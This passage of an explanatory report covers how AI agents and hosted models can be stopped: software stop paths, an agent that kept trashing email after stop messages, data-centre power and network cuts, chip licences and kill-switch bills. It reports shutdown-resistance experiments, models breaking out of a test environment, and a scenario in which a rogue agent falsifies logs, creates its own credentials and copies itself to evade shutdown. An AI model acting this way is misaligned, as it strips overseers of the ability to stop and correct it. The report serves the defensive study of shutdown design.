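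These figures are hypothetical, and changing any of them changes the answer. If the utility could restore power remotely in six hours, the saving would fall to about $3.4 million, and the spending would be worthwhile only if such outages happened more than once every two or three years. The calculation also leaves out deaths, which could outweigh everything else in a winter blackout. The same crews also repair storm damage and maintain equipment, so only part of their cost counts toward the fallback.

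An operator can reduce the cost by maintaining manual control only of what it must keep running. A water company might do this for the pumps that supply hospitals and fire hydrants, and accept low pressure elsewhere. Neighbouring utilities can also share spare transformers and controllers, if one attack is unlikely to leave them all needing the same spares at once.

A company should practice manual operation on a simulator first, then at one station at a time when demand is low. Before the exercise, staff need printed diagrams and settings, radios that don't depend on the company network, and limits at which the supervisor will stop the exercise. It should last through at least one change of shift, because the first crew may know things that aren't written down and that the second crew doesn't know. Afterwards, the AI should return in advisory mode while people keep control and compare its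 proposals with what they are doing.

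## AI agents: where software-only off-switches fall short

If operators at a waterworks stop trusting its AI, they can still turn the valves by hand. An AI agent that sorts email or books travel acts only on accounts, files and other programs, so its user has to stop it through software. The stop command passes through several programs, often run by different companies, and can fail at any of them.

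### The path of a stop command

A hosted agent runs on a company's servers. Suppose a user has asked one to tidy a mailbox and now wants it to stop. Tapping "stop" in an app sends a command over the network to the agent program, the ordinary software that operates the agent. This program works in a loop. It sends the task and the results so far to the model, which another company may host. The model returns text, such as a request to delete 20 messages, and the program carries out the request through a tool, here a connector to the mail service.

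The model can't delete anything by itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that its output becomes an action only because the program holds the password or digital key to the account. Shutting down the program or cancelling its key therefore works whatever the model produces.

| Stage | What a stop there does | How it fails, and how the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Turns a tap or a typed word into a command | The app merely hides the agent's progress; the mailbox keeps changing |
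| Network | Carries the command to the agent program | The phone has no signal; the app shows no confirmation |
| Agent program | Ends the loop | The program treats the command as conversation; new actions appear in its log |
| Model provider | Refuses the agent's further requests | The program carries out instructions it has already received; actions continue for a while |
| Tools | Block one kind of action | The program finds another route; the log shows failed attempts, then a success |
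| Outside services | Withdraw the agent's access to an account | The service completes an order it has already accepted; a charge appears later |

A stop button may not stop an AI agent by itself. In the workplace chat service Slack, clicking the button on an agent's session sends a notice to the agent's program. The developer's code must then end the work, clean up and confirm that it has stopped, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*. If that code contains a mistake, the agent may keep working even though the button looks and clicks the same.

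Buyers can seldom find out in advance how well an agent's stop works. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 widely used agents, including whether they had emergency stops. It has no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety. Those entries cover more than stops, but the gaps suggest that a buyer should test the stop before relying on it.

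### The agent that kept deleting email

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta, described how she had been unable to use her phone to stop an AI agent. The agent, OpenClaw, is an open-source program that takes instructions through chat apps and runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

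Yue had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can read at once. Compaction removed the instruction to wait.

At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She typed "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands to trash old messages. She ran to the Mac mini and ended every process on it, according to further posts quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

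It is unclear how many emails Yue lost. IBTimes UK writes that thousands vanished, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The evidence comes from Yue herself, who called the episode a "rookie mistake", but it is hard to dismiss because the screenshot shows commands continuing after each message.

Yue's fix was also software, since she didn't cut the power. It worked because the computer's operating system can end a program without waiting for it to interpret a message, whereas the messages she sent from her phone had to go through the agent.

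OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists phrases that abort a running task, including all three of Yue's. The user must send the phrase as a message on its own. By default, the program passes other messages to the model at its next step. Someone who types "stop, those are my tax records" may therefore add to the conversation without stopping the task.

Even a short delay in stopping an agent can do a lot of damage. If an agent trashes 20 messages with each command and issues a command every five seconds, it will trash 720 messages during three minutes of failed attempts to stop it.

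### Four shortfalls

An off-switch that shares a computer or permissions with the agent is unreliable, even if the agent never resists being stopped. For example, an agent on a laptop might start a video conversion that uses up all the memory and freezes the whole computer, including the window with the stop button. Or an agent asked to speed up a slow computer might close an unfamiliar program that happens to be its off-switch.

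Some experiments have found behaviour that looks more like resistance. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, an AI model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials. On the physical robot, software read the shutdown button. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes such behaviour in an earlier, purely computer-based Palisade test to unclear instructions, but doesn't claim that clearer ones would always prevent it.

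For someone designing a stop, the cause matters less than what the agent can change. Clear instructions are worth writing, but a stop should still work when the agent doesn't follow them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning, with system-level privileges. On a laptop, this could mean running the agent under a restricted account and the stop program under an administrator's. An assessor can test this setup by logging in with the agent's permissions and trying to disable the stop.

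A remote switch also needs a working connection. A hosted agent keeps running when its user's phone loses signal, so someone who sets an agent to buy concert tickets and then boards a train may be unable to stop it until the next station. Like a machine with a radio-controlled stop, an agent program could pause if it loses contact with the user's device for a few minutes. This would suit an agent that spends money but would be a nuisance for one meant to work overnight. A sensible compromise is to pause only actions that are hard to reverse.

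Stopping an agent's main process may leave other work running. Suppose a travel agent program has handed the hotel search to a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job, and has scheduled a flight purchase for midnight. If the user stops the main agent before then, the purchase still goes through. Similarly, if a company runs the same agent on ten servers to share the work, a stop command sent to one leaves the other nine running.

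Turning off the computer may only postpone a scheduled job. When Anthropic added scheduled tasks to its Cowork agent in February 2026, the program skipped any task that fell due while the computer was asleep, then ran it when the computer woke up (Willison, 2026). That is convenient for a weekly report, but it means a user who closes the laptop to prevent a task has only delayed it. OpenClaw's background processes need a separate command to end them, and OpenClaw advises users to ask the agent to run it, which may not work if the agent is malfunctioning.

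Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, sets out a fuller procedure for agents under test, which would also suit agents in ordinary use:

1. While the agent works, the system records every task that it starts, schedules or delegates, in a place where the agent can't alter the record.
2. Before stopping the agent, the shutdown controller disables any program set to start when the agent goes quiet. Otherwise the stop itself could set off new work.
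3. The controller cancels running and queued tasks, turns off schedules and withdraws the agent's access to accounts. It also disables saved instructions that could restart the work.
4. A separate checker looks for processes, tasks and permissions that remain.

If other people depend on a service the agent runs, a trusted replacement has to take over before the controller shuts the agent down. Without a complete record, the controller can't tell which jobs belong to the agent and may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping them all.

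Finally, no switch can undo an action already taken. If an agent sends a complaint to a landlord when it was only supposed to draft one, stopping the agent doesn't unsend the letter. Perez makes the same point about payments, orders and changed records. The Singapore Consensus therefore makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing its effects when necessary, as well as for halting it. This duty is useful when the agent has changed a file, but a letter the landlord has already read can't be taken back.

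Limiting the damage in advance is often better. A mail program can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a bank can cap an agent's spending at $200 a day. Deleted messages can go to a trash folder before the mail service erases them. The commands in Yue's screenshot appear to have moved emails to the trash, where users can usually recover them for a time. The failed stop may therefore have done less lasting harm than she feared.

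### The off-switch game

These shortfalls would matter less if an AI agent had a reason to leave its off-switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when it would have one. In the paper's model, an AI is considering an action worth U to a person, while switching off is worth zero. The AI doesn't know U exactly, but its goal is to do what is best for the person. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

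If the person always chooses correctly, the gain from leaving the switch to them is:

gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average, weighted by the AI's estimate of the probabilities. The first term is the value of letting the person decide, since they allow the action only when U is positive. The second is the best the AI can do alone.

Suppose U has a 60 per cent chance of being +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, so without the person, the AI's best choice is to switch itself off, which is worth 0. If the AI waits, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, a gain of 6 over switching off.

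The AI can also gain by waiting when it expects the action to be good. If the chance of +10 rises to 80 per cent, acting alone is worth 4 and waiting is worth 8.

This result may not hold if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the 80 per cent case, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. If the person is wrong more than a third of the time, the value of waiting falls below 4 and the AI does better by acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

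The result also fails when the AI is certain of its goal. If it is sure that U is +10, acting alone and waiting for a perfect judge are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by waiting. If there is any chance the person will press the switch by mistake, waiting is worth less than 10, and the AI has a reason to bypass the switch. The formula uses the AI's own estimate of U, so that reason is just as strong when the AI is certain but wrong.

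According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), making an AI very unsure of what people want would give it a strong incentive to defer to them but leave it too inefficient to be useful. The off-switch game also covers only one decision, and the AI can learn how much the action is worth to the person only from that person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with another source of information might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

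The game is a good argument for building AI that treats a stop command as evidence about what people want. It doesn't show that any existing agent does this, and assessors have no reliable way to extract a language model's estimates of what people want. They should therefore test the off-switch on the assumption that the agent won't cooperate.

### What software switches do well

Despite these weaknesses, people should usually try a software switch first, partly because it can be selective. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but buyers should test that claim. The Singapore Consensus likewise recommends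 graded steps, starting with slowing an agent, then pausing, isolating and finally terminating it.

OpenAI used a selective stop after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused research-cluster runs of its most advanced models if those runs could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided whether each workload could safely resume. Cutting power to the clusters would also have stopped harmless work.

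Software can also act without waiting for someone to notice a problem. OpenAI doesn't yet rely on this for the most serious cases. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that acts every two seconds could take 1,800 actions in that hour. OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

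That is the right direction for harm that happens faster than people can respond, but an automatic stop works only if something triggers it. In Anthropic's tests, its own monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, Axios reports. These attacks were specially designed, so the figures don't show how often monitoring misses ordinary faults. Monitoring also uses computing power, roughly 20 per cent as much as the work it monitors, according to OpenAI. A more sensitive trigger would catch more real problems but also interrupt more legitimate work.

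Software switches work at a distance, which is essential when the agent's servers are in another country. But the system has to verify who is sending a remote stop command. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's. Requiring a separate login would prevent this, but a frightened user might then have to remember a password. One solution is to let many people pause an agent but allow only a few to delete its work or restart it.

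A software stop can also record who used it, what was running and which tasks it cancelled. Investigators and anyone deciding whether to restart the agent need this information. Suddenly cutting the power may corrupt the logs, so when there is time, the operator should try the software stop first and use the physical one only if that fails.

### When a physical cut adds something

A physical power cutoff is most useful when the agent controls something that can hurt people. A robot's stop button should be hardwired to the motors' power supply, which the button in the Palisade trials was not. The designer still has to plan for the loss of power, which can make a robot drop its load or, if it walks, fall over.

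The same applies to devices that an agent controls remotely, such as ovens, pumps and door locks. Perez imagines an agent letting an internet-connected oven overheat when the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. A wall switch would let the child, or a neighbour, turn off the oven without a login or a connection. The agent could keep sending commands, but the oven would have no power to carry them out. A door lock needs a mechanical release rather than a power switch.

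On a local machine such as Yue's Mac mini, holding down the power button or pulling the plug can stop an agent even when the screen has frozen. It also stops sub-agents and background jobs on the same machine, but not work the agent has handed to outside services. The agent may start again when the computer does, so the owner should disconnect the network before switching it back on, then remove the agent from the list of programs that start automatically and check for scheduled tasks. Cutting the power can damage files that the computer was writing, but if the agent was deleting files, letting it continue would usually do more harm.

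A hosted agent that acts only on online accounts gives its user nothing useful to unplug. If the user turns off their phone or laptop, the agent program and the model keep running on other companies' computers. Often the user's best way to stop the agent independently is to sign in to the mail service or bank directly and withdraw the agent's access, which works even if the agent program has stopped responding. It is worth finding that setting before giving an agent access to the account.

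## Data centres and chips: physical means of stopping a hosted model

The user of a hosted agent has no equipment to unplug that would stop it, but the companies that own the chips, the building and the cables do. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, published in November 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several "intervention levels" at which somebody could interrupt an AI system, from the hardware up to the software and the network. Each level has an owner, meaning whoever has technical control of the switch, which may not be the company that developed the AI.

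A cut at any level can be narrow or broad. The table starts with the narrowest physical cut, and its times are rough estimates for a site with staff on duty.

| Cut | Who can make it, and how fast | What else stops | How it fails, and how the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, often with eight AI chips | Data-centre staff or a remote administrator; seconds | Other work on that server | The job restarts on another server; users still get answers |
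| A rack of servers | Staff, at the rack's breakers; minutes on foot | Every customer with a server in the rack | The rack has two power feeds and somebody cuts only one; the lights stay on |
| A room | Anyone at the emergency power-off button, if there is one; about a second | Everything in the room, including cooling | A broken wire leaves the button dead; only a test reveals it |
| A whole site | The site's electrical staff; minutes | Every customer at the site | One generator or battery stays connected; some rooms keep running |
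| Network links | The site's network staff, in minutes; outside telecoms companies, in hours or longer | Every online service at the site | Somebody misses a cable or a radio link; traffic continues |
| Grid supply | The electricity company; seconds after it decides to act | Perhaps nothing, if the site has backup power | Generators take over; the model keeps answering |

Most servers contain a small management computer that can switch the main machine off even after its operating system has frozen. This computer also relies on software, and an attacker may have taken it over. Pulling out every power cable is slower but more reliable.

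Turning off one server rarely stops a large service. Axios points out that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so they have no single off switch. Before anyone orders a system cut off, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, how to reach that mechanism's owner, and how to check that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or an internet address may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader measures at once.

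### The red button by the computer-room door

Some computer rooms already have an emergency stop. Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt, requires these rooms to have a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment, shut down the air handling and close the fire dampers. According to EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC*, the lights can stay on, and authorised staff and emergency responders must be able to reach the switch easily.

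The computer room's shutdown button is there for firefighters. EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* (2006) describes a crew arriving with a water hose. Shutting off the building's main supply makes the rest of the building safe, but the computer room's equipment stays live because it has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries. Lamendola's *National Electrical Code Top Ten Tips* adds that an emergency generator may also be feeding the room.

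NFPA, which publishes the code, defines a remote disconnect control as a device and circuit that operates the disconnecting means through a relay or equivalent. In a common design, the button sends current to a coil that trips a breaker. The circuit is hardwired, but a broken wire disables the button, whereas a broken wire on the factory press stops the machine. Designers accept this weakness because otherwise one loose wire could shut down the room.

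Operators worry far more about unwanted stops. IT managers "dread" these emergency buttons as single points of failure, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You*. Programmers call a cover over such a button a "molly-guard", reputedly after a colleague's small daughter, Molly, who switched off an IBM mainframe twice in one day. In January 2005 the blogging service LiveJournal went offline after another customer at its data centre reportedly pressed the emergency button. These anecdotes don't show how often accidents happen, but they explain why operators looked for a way to avoid having the button.

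Article 645 of the National Electrical Code (NEC) relaxes some wiring rules, notably for cables under a raised floor, in computer rooms that meet its conditions. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor lists several of these conditions, including a dedicated cooling system, fire-resistant separation from the rest of the building and a means of disconnecting the power. A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules instead doesn't need an emergency power-off button. EC&M's *2011 NEC and Information Technology Equipment* explains that the 2011 edition made this choice clearer and allowed more flexible disconnect controls for critical operations. The 2026 edition preserves the choice. State law can be stricter. In California, *Section 2565.3* of the California Code of Regulations, a workplace-safety rule, requires a disconnect in these rooms, subject to an exception.

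The emergency power-off button is the nearest thing a hosted model has to an emergency stop, because it is one of the few existing controls that cut off the backup batteries as well as the main supply. Many operators have designed their data centres to avoid having to install one. They will probably do the same under a new mandate if it allows them to, but they will have good reason to oppose a mandate that requires a single button for a whole room.

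A better rule would require a separate cutoff for each row of racks or each customer, and would keep the cooling running. Trained staff would operate the AI cutoff, so it can sit behind a locked cover and require a second deliberate action, unlike the firefighters' button, which a stranger must be able to find in smoke.

### The Brown University ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether the US government could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting its electricity. The paper places a power cut last in a sequence of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and most costly.

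| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the deployer that runs the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the AI voluntarily and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts or keys that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on hardware the developer doesn't control |
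| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Telecoms carriers, internet exchanges, the owner of a shared data centre | Many companies must act, one missed path is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

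The last step matters only if the earlier ones fail. The developer might be unwilling or unable to act, the AI might have compromised the systems used to control it, or people might take too long to agree that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues stress that these failures could happen together, because a capable AI seeking to avoid shutdown would try to cause them. It could, for example, deceive the people in charge or feed them false monitoring data.

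The scenario is deliberately moderate. A mid-sized company licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates new credentials for itself. It demands payments disguised as consulting fees, and it gives the company false logs that show nothing wrong.

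In that situation the data centre's owner is well placed to help, because the owner knows which racks the company rents and could switch them off without disturbing the other tenants. But the owner has to believe a stranger's warning about a paying customer whose logs look clean, and may fear a lawsuit if the warning is wrong. A contract that lets the owner suspend a dangerous customer would reduce that fear and would be much easier to arrange than a new legal power over the grid.

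Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI had to be stopped by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law." Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the electricity rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the AI could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. Colgan and colleagues still consider the courts the realistic route if companies won't act voluntarily, and grid disconnection a weak fallback.

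They identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The section on judging the laws and bills covers who may give such an order.

The legal finding covers only compulsory power cuts in the United States, and doesn't apply to a data centre switching off its own equipment. Colgan and colleagues also accept that legal obstacles might quickly be set aside in a civilisational emergency. The gap is most serious for an AI that is dangerous enough to stop but not dangerous enough for officials to act first and defend themselves in court later.

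American officials can already move data centres off the grid when electricity is short. In July 2026 the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their backup generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October let a distributor direct large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). These measures free up electricity for other customers but keep the computers running, so they would not stop a model.

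### Minutes of battery, days of diesel

Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024 a transmission-line fault in Northern Virginia, which has an exceptional concentration of data centres, led to a sudden loss of about 1.5 gigawatts of demand as data centres switched to their own power. In the summer of 2025, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, a fire at a substation in Loudoun County left data centres on backup power for several days.

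Cutting the grid supply achieves little because backup power can keep a data centre running. Suppose a site's computers and cooling use 60 megawatts, its batteries last five minutes and its tanks hold 48 hours of diesel. The batteries would power the site until its generators started, and the generators could then run it until the diesel ran out.

| Time after the grid cut | Power source | Is the model running? |
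|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Batteries take over | Yes |
| 15 seconds | Generators start; batteries still carry the load | Yes |
| 1 minute | Generators carry the load and recharge the batteries | Yes |
| 5 minutes | Generators; without them, the batteries would now be empty | Yes |
| 48 hours | The tanks run dry and the batteries take over again | Yes |
| 48 hours 5 minutes | None | No |

Large generators burn roughly 270 litres of diesel per megawatt-hour, so this site would use about 16,000 litres an hour. A tanker carrying 30,000 litres would run it for less than two more hours. Officials who couldn't get into the building could therefore shut the site down by blocking fuel deliveries, but only after two days.

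To stop the computers in seconds, staff have to open the breakers between the UPS and the racks on both feeds, which cuts power from the grid, the generators and the batteries together. An order that names only the grid connection leaves the generators and batteries running. An assessor can test the breakers on one rack by opening them and checking that every server loses power.

Rojas (2026), in *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips skipped backup*, describes a large AI data centre with no generators or UPS batteries, so cutting its grid supply would stop it almost immediately. Its engineers rely on a grid supply they rate at "four nines", or 99.99 per cent availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year.

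Cutting grid power would do almost nothing at sites that generate most of their own electricity. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. Shutting off the gas might not stop them either. When a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026, it ran on diesel. A regulator therefore needs a list of each site's power sources before an emergency.

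Cutting off several large sites at once could also disturb the grid, because generators would suddenly produce more power than customers were using. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, describes a loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand in Virginia and argues that reliability rules need updating. An official planning a shutdown should agree in advance with the grid operator on the order in which sites will be disconnected, unless the danger from the AI leaves no time for a staged shutdown.

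### Finding every copy

A power cut works only where the model is running, and a model needs far less hardware to run than to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips. At one byte each, the finished model's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight newer chips. Colgan and colleagues note that the places able to run a model are therefore more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than those able to train it.

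Commercial services also switch between sites automatically. If one site stops responding, a load balancer sends users' requests to other sites, and a scheduler may start more copies of the model there to handle them. These programs respond the same way to a deliberate shutdown as to a power failure. To stop the model, the operator therefore has to disable the automatic transfer first or shut down every site that serves it.

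An escaping AI could also copy itself deliberately. A 671-gigabyte file takes about nine minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, so the hypothetical site could send it more than 300 times in its 48 hours on diesel. Operators who have to choose between cutting the power and cutting the network should usually cut the network first. Isolated machines can't send copies or attack anyone outside, and investigators can still examine their memory, which a power cut would erase. But remote administrators lose access too, so the site needs staff who can finish the shutdown by hand.

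*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that faster shutdown of servers or data centres may be only "a minor palliative", since people may not recognise how powerful an AI has become until too late. Colgan and colleagues likewise accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. A fast physical cutoff is still worth having for an agent that hasn't yet spread, since operators can't know in advance which of the two they will face.

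Once a developer has published a model's weights for download, no switch can recall them. Authorities can shut down large services that host the model, which would reduce how many people use it and how much work it does, but they can't establish that they have found every copy, because anyone may have saved one on a disk. Physical controls are therefore most useful for models whose weights the developer has kept private.

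Restoring power also needs a plan. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containing an AI from neutralising it, and warns that lifting containment too early recreates the original danger. A hostile AI might have left dormant copies on other devices. Even if the AI is not hostile, many servers start automatically when power returns, and the scheduler may then reload the model. Under the reset rule for factory machines, which suits this case well, restoring power should not restart the model. Staff should keep the network disconnected and remove or preserve the disks before restoring service.

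### Switches inside the chip

Some researchers propose building the control into the AI chip, so that it works wherever the chip goes. In one design, the chip would run at full speed only with a valid licence:

1. The manufacturer stores a cryptographic key in a protected part of the chip.
2. A licensing body issues a digitally signed licence for that chip, valid for a fixed period.
3. The chip uses its key to check the signature, and a protected clock or counter tells it when the licence has run out.
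4. Without a new licence, the chip slows down or stops.

The checks for this control would normally run in the chip's firmware, which can contain mistakes, rather than being hardwired. They would also be hard to add securely to chips already in use.

Stopping chips by letting their licences expire is slow. If each licence lasts 30 days and chips renew at different times, a chip would keep running for 15 days on average after the licensing body refused all renewals, and for 30 days at worst. One-day licences would cut the average to 12 hours, but a failure at the licensing body lasting more than a day would then stop every chip that depends on it, including those in hospitals. A direct stop command would be faster, but an attacker or the AI could block the network connection it needs.

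US legislation has concentrated on chip location. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, mainly to prevent smuggling, but would not require a remote off-switch. Under Representative Ted Lieu's proposed kill-switch legislation, the AI company would disable or throttle its own systems, without a physical switch, DW reports.

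Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes built-in kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would be a permanent weakness that owners couldn't control and that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s that gave officials a way to read messages. Researchers found security flaws in it, and users didn't trust it. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over alleged backdoors in its chips.

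Supporters of chip controls reply that a licence doesn't need a backdoor. The design could be public, and the chip could check its licence without revealing the owner's data. Manufacturers already sign the firmware that modern AI chips accept, so a stolen signing key is a danger even without a kill switch.

That addresses the complaint about secrecy, but the chips would still share a weakness because they rely on the same licensing keys. Anyone who stole the keys could disable chips around the world or keep forbidden ones running. Requiring signatures from two separate bodies would make theft harder, and slowing unlicensed chips instead of stopping them would limit the damage from a mistake. A breaker is still simpler and faster for a known data centre that officials can enter. Chip licences would add most where the chips are hidden or abroad, but hostile owners would have time and physical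 access to attack the chips.

### If an AI has spread worldwide

Vermeer (2025), of the research institute RAND, considered what the United States could do alone if a catastrophically dangerous AI had already spread around the world, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Shutting down the internet would disrupt essential services and probably leave parts of the network working. Detonating nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses could damage electronics, but ordinary buildings would shield many computers. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake detonations elsewhere for the start of a war. Using other AI programs to hunt the rogue one is speculative and could create a second uncontrolled AI. Vermeer concluded that none of these options is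 likely to be reliable, which makes it much more important to prevent the AI from spreading and to plan before a crisis.

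## Judging the laws and bills on AI shutdown

Even if staff can stop a dangerous AI model in seconds, its owner might refuse to do so or fail to keep the means of stopping it in working order. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), an American bill, is the most detailed proposal for dealing with both problems. It would require the largest AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, by whatever means, and would let the government order them to use it. The bill does not require a physical control or routine tests.

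| Question | H.R. 9917 | California's November 2026 recommendations | EU AI Act, Article 14 | California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Companies selling access to very costly models | Developers of large AI systems | Makers and users of high-risk AI systems | Developers of very costly models; operators of large computing clusters |
| What must be possible? | Four actions, from suspending one account to a full shutdown | Shutting down the model | Intervening, or halting the system in a safe state | A prompt "full shutdown" |
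| What triggers it? | A listed incident | An emergency in which the company won't act | The overseer's judgment | Conditions the developer sets in advance |
| Who decides? | The company or the Homeland Security Secretary | The company, then the state | The person overseeing the system | The developer |
| Who tests it? | Officials, but only after an order | Independent verifiers | The maker, or an outside body for some products, before sale | Independent auditors, yearly |
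| What appeal exists? | To the department, then a federal court | For a bill to settle | None needed, as no official gives an order | None needed, as only a court could have compelled a shutdown |
| Must there be a physical control? | No | For a bill to settle | No | No |

### A shutdown under export law

The US government has already caused a company to switch off AI models worldwide, using a law written for other purposes. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let users find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

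The order was aimed at some users, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The government let some vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Nearly all users lost the service for more than two weeks.

A cooperative developer can therefore stop a hosted model without a kill-switch law. Anthropic lacked a narrower control to keep permitted users connected. The legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible but the facts murky, and Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises his main complaint as the lack of a coherent standard for using such power.

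### Which companies H.R. 9917 covers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face's systems.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company must comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency CISA, would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

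The revenue test has a serious flaw. A model released in January earned nothing the year before, so if each model counts separately, its developer could escape the duty for almost a year. By then the developer may have replaced it with a newer model that is also exempt. Counting revenue from all of a developer's covered models would close this gap.

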